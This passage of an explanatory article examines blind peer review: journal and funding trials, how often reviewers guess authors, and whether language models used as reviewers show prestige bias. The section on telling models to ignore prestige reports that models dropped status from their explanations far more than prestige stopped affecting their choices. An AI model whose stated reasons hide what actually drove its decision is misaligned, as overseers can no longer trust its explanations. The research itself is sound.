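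The society that owns the journal has since decided to move all its remaining journals to double-anonymous review, the *Journal of Applied Ecology* announced in *Switching to double-anonymous peer review* (2023). Authors there must not sign their replies to reviewers, but they can put their names in cover letters to the editors, so editors can still learn who wrote a paper. Srivastava, Bernardino and colleagues (2024), in *Editors Are Biased Too*, reanalysed the trial data and found bias among the editors as well, after adjusting for reviewers' bias and the quality of the papers. They recommend triple-blind review, which hides the authors from the editor too. Editors also decide which papers go to reviewers, and at *Functional Ecology* 62% of papers were not sent out.

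### What a trial of a policy measures

Both journals put each paper through only one kind of review. Their trials compare average outcomes between two random sets of papers, so they measure the effect of a policy but don't show how the same text would have fared under two different affiliations.

Suppose a journal accepts 20% of papers from prestigious universities and 10% of other papers when referees see the authors' names. When it hides the names, it accepts 16% and 10%. Hiding them has cut the gap from 10 points to 6. The 4-point drop includes every reaction to the author line, whether to fame, sex, country or institution. The remaining 6 points may reflect better papers, or bias that survived because referees worked out who the authors were.

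Recognition also dilutes the measured effect. If a share *q* of referees recognise the author of a blind paper and then behave as if they had seen the name, then

measured effect = (1 − *q*) × effect of truly not knowing.

Referees in Blank's trial correctly guessed who wrote 45.6% of the blinded papers. If blinding had no effect on those papers, the trial measured only 54% of the full effect, and the 7-point drop it found would have been about 13 points had no referee guessed correctly. The 13-point estimate is more useful to a researcher who wants to know how strongly names influence referees, but the 7-point figure is more useful to an editor choosing a policy, because future referees will guess too.

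### How often reviewers guess the authors

The studies that Snodgrass reviewed, most of them from medicine and psychology, found that blinding succeeded for between 53% and 79% of reviewers. Two of these studies show how much the details matter:

- Ceci and Peters, who had run the experiment with resubmitted articles, questioned 146 reviewers at six psychology journals in a later study. Of these, 35.6% correctly named at least one author. The figure fell to 25.7% without the cases in which the journal had forgotten to remove a title page or the authors had given themselves away.
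- At five biomedical journals, blinding worked for 79% of reviewers when the other, unblinded reviewer of the paper did not know the authors, but for only 53% when that reviewer did.

Blinding fails most often for well-known authors, whose names probably have the most influence. Reviewers also overestimate how well they can guess who wrote a paper. In Blank's trial, 50.9% of the referees of blind papers thought they knew the author, and about a tenth of those who thought so were wrong. Reviewers at the *American Journal of Public Health* were wrong in 16% of their identifications. They relied mainly on authors' references to their own earlier work, which many journals leave in the text.

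Some fields are harder to blind than others. Ecologists, for example, are often associated with particular species or study sites, as *Functional Ecology* warned when it announced its trial in *Single vs double-blind peer review* (2019). Most of the older figures also predate the widespread use of preprints and search engines. But even in 2019, 83% of the 657 papers submitted to one neuroscience conference were not available online during review, according to Uchida's *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?* (2025). Blind reviewers there who tried to name the authors were usually wrong, although the question was optional and those who answered may not be typical.

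Blinding does not seem to make reviews worse. In *The effects of blinding on the quality of peer review*, a randomised trial from 1990, reviews of blinded manuscripts scored 3.5 out of 5 for quality, compared with 3.1 for unblinded ones. Snodgrass lists four other studies that found no improvement.

### The advantage that remains

In 2020, the Arnold and Mabel Beckman Foundation, which funds young scientists in chemistry and the life sciences in the United States, began hiding applicants' identities in the first stage of its main award. Hultgren, Patras and Hicks (2024), in *Blinding reduces institutional prestige bias during initial review of applications*, compared the four award years before the change with the four after it. For each group of applicants, they divided the rate of invitations to submit a full application by the rate for all applicants.

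| | Identities shown, 2017–2020 | Identities hidden, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial applications | 1,365 | 926 |
| Invited to apply in full | 405 (30%) | 392 (42%) |
| Top ten institutions, relative to average | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Institutions outside the ranking, relative to average | 0.70 | 0.88 |

Part of this shift occurred because the foundation invited about the same number of people from a smaller pool. Any ratio of this kind moves towards 1 as the overall invitation rate rises, and it would be exactly 1 for every group if everyone were invited. Odds ratios avoid most of this problem. The published figures imply that about 47% of applicants from the top ten institutions received an invitation before the change and 51% after it, while the rate for unranked institutions rose from about 21% to 37%. The odds ratio between the two groups fell from roughly 3.4 to 1.7, so the top institutions'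 advantage did shrink substantially.

Some of the change persisted in the later stages, where reviewers could see names. Applicants from the top ten institutions won awards at 2.5 times the average rate before and 1.8 times after, though the second figure is based on only 32 awards.

This was not a randomised trial, and different people applied in the two periods. The pandemic reduced the number of applications. The foundation also told reviewers that it wanted to study prestige bias, which may have made them more generous to proposals that seemed to come from weaker institutions. Besides hiding names and affiliations, it stopped giving reviewers a short CV and a list of each applicant's funding, so they saw only a proposal, one page longer than before. Some of the earlier advantage may therefore have come from applicants' records.

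The top institutions' remaining advantage in invitations is too large to be due to chance. Hultgren and colleagues suggest that it may reflect stronger candidates, better laboratories, or more help with writing applications. Reviewers may also have recognized some applicants, since the foundation did not disqualify a proposal just because a reviewer could guess who had written it. Removing the rest of the gap would mean rejecting stronger proposals if the candidates really were better, but if they only had more help, the gap would be unfair even though reviewers judged only what was on the page.

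Uchida had both blind and non-blind reviewers score every paper, so differences between applicants in different years cannot explain the results. Applicants from the top 20 institutions scored 0.79 points higher than other applicants on a ten-point scale when reviewers saw names and 0.54 points higher when they did not. This reduction was only marginally significant. Reviewers were not shown affiliations and had to infer the institution from the applicant's name, which probably weakened the effect. As in Blank's trial, hiding names lowered scores mainly for near-top institutions (here, those ranked 6 to 20), although the differences between ranks could be due to chance.

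Narrowing the gap in scores did not always narrow the gap in acceptances by much. Uchida calculated which papers the conference would have accepted using only the non-blind scores or only the blind ones. Applicants from lower-ranked institutions would have been 18 percentage points less likely to be accepted with non-blind scores and 17 points less likely with blind ones. Blinding helped students much more, cutting their disadvantage from 12 points to 1.

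Uchida also checked whether blind reviewers chose worse papers. Five years later, the papers that blind scores would have selected had about as many citations as those non-blind scores would have. The data rule out an average difference of more than about five citations. If names carried much useful information about quality, as the statistical-discrimination defence requires, blind reviewers should have chosen worse papers.

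### Hiding the affiliation from a model

A language model bases its review on the text it receives, so an affiliation missing from that text can't directly influence the review. Unlike a human reviewer, the model also can't learn the authors' identities from colleagues. When versions of a manuscript differ only in the author line, removing that line makes them identical, which eliminates the gap between affiliations.

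A manuscript can reveal where it came from even after the affiliation is removed. It may mention a university's computing cluster or ethics committee, or cite the same group a dozen times. The model may also recognize the paper from a preprint in its training data, as GPT-4o mini apparently did when it identified *PNAS* authors from the text alone. If it can search the web, as the AAAI-26 system could, it may find the preprint there. An editor could estimate how much the blind manuscripts reveal by asking the model, in a separate session, to name the institution behind each one.

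GPT-4o mini gave lower scores to papers with no author shown, so a journal that used such a model and made blinding optional might penalise the authors who chose it. Blinding every paper avoids this problem. Fox and colleagues argue that optional blinding is also unlikely to reduce bias much among human reviewers, because authors from rich and English-speaking countries are the least likely to request it.

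### A test that left the names in

Lu, Luo and Yu (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, asked whether a model's scores contain information about a paper beyond its authors' standing. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o referee papers presented at major finance meetings in 2024, then checked which of the 276 papers in their main analysis had appeared in one of three leading finance journals within two years. A paper that scored one standard deviation higher was 44% more likely to appear there, an increase of 2.9 percentage points over the base rate of 6.5%.

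The team left in the authors' names, affiliations and acknowledgements, and adjusted for whether any author worked at a top-20 finance school, how much the authors had already published in the three journals, and whether any had been an editor there. The score still predicted publication, while none of these three measures did. Lu and colleagues conclude that who wrote the paper does not explain the information in the score.

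This result is compatible with strong affiliation bias, because the regression tests whether the score contains something besides prestige, not whether prestige affects the score. Suppose GPT-4o had added two points out of 100 to every paper from a top-20 school, a large bonus given that the standard deviation of all scores was only 2.4. Adjusting for school would remove the bonus, and the rest of the score would predict publication exactly as well as before.

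Standing's apparent lack of influence on publication is also uncertain, because only 18 of the papers appeared in the three journals. The 95% interval for the effect of a top-20 school runs from less than half the odds of publication to about three times the odds.

A check of GPT-4o's memory of the papers gives weak evidence that names affected its answers. When the team asked whether each of the 276 papers had been published, GPT-4o answered yes for about 10 when given only the title, and for about 28 when also given the authors' names. Yes answers were no more common for papers that journals later published. GPT-4o may have associated the names with success, or with other papers by the same people. Scoring the same papers again without their title pages and acknowledgements would be a much better test of whether names influence the scores.

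### Telling a model to ignore prestige

Hiding the affiliation is not always practical, for example when a reader asks a chatbot to choose among published papers. Jinadu and colleagues tested instructions in that setting on eight models, using 250 research questions. Across all instructions, 39.2% of recommendations changed after the team swapped the papers' status details as described earlier.

The mild instruction told the model not to consider "author fame, institution prestige, h-index, or citation counts". The strong one told it to ignore all signs of prestige, including the venue, and to judge only the abstract. The table shows how often the model's recommendation changed and how often its explanation referred to things like citations, impact or fame.

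| Instruction | Explanation mentions status | Recommendation changes after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 31.6% | 44.2% |
| Mild | 13.4% | 41.9% |
| Strong | 7.6% | 31.4% |

The strong instruction cut mentions of status by about three quarters but changed recommendations by less than a third. An editor who checked only the explanations would therefore think the instruction had worked much better than it had. This is not very surprising, because the instruction also told the model to justify its choice only by the research content. The model could comply by leaving prestige out of its explanation, whether or not prestige had affected its choice.

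The strong instruction may have had a larger effect on choices than the figures in the table, because random variation would have changed some recommendations even without a swap. If 20% would have changed anyway, the instruction reduced the excess from about 24 percentage points to 11, or by more than half. Running each unchanged list twice would measure how often recommendations change at random. Only 40.9% of the changed recommendations moved to a paper with higher status after the swap.

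The mild instruction appeared to backfire in the three most capable models. The share of changed recommendations rose from 21.2% to 26.0% for GPT-5.4, from 27.6% to 32.0% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26.4% to 28.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. None of these increases is significant on its own, but the three combined are (*p* = 0.02). A possible explanation is that the models ignored the cues listed in the instruction and relied more on the venue, which was not listed and had been the strongest cue in the team's pilot. The strong instruction did mention the venue, and it reduced the share of changes in all eight models.

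In another test, the team gave one middling paper an inflated record, and even the strong instruction only reduced the share of recommendations that changed from 21.8% to 21.0%. In the economics experiment, GPT-4o mini still favoured Harvard and MIT after a longer prompt that included an ambiguous remark about famous authors.

None of this shows how well an instruction would work against affiliation bias in a review. In the team's pilot, the venue had far more weight than the affiliation, and the estimated effect of a prestigious affiliation was slightly negative, so most of the influence the instructions had to overcome probably came from other cues. Recommending a paper also differs from reviewing one. The models chose the most relevant of ten papers from their abstracts, whereas a reviewer usually judges one full manuscript. A small preference can easily change which of ten similar papers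 comes first, but it may barely change a reviewer's score for one paper.
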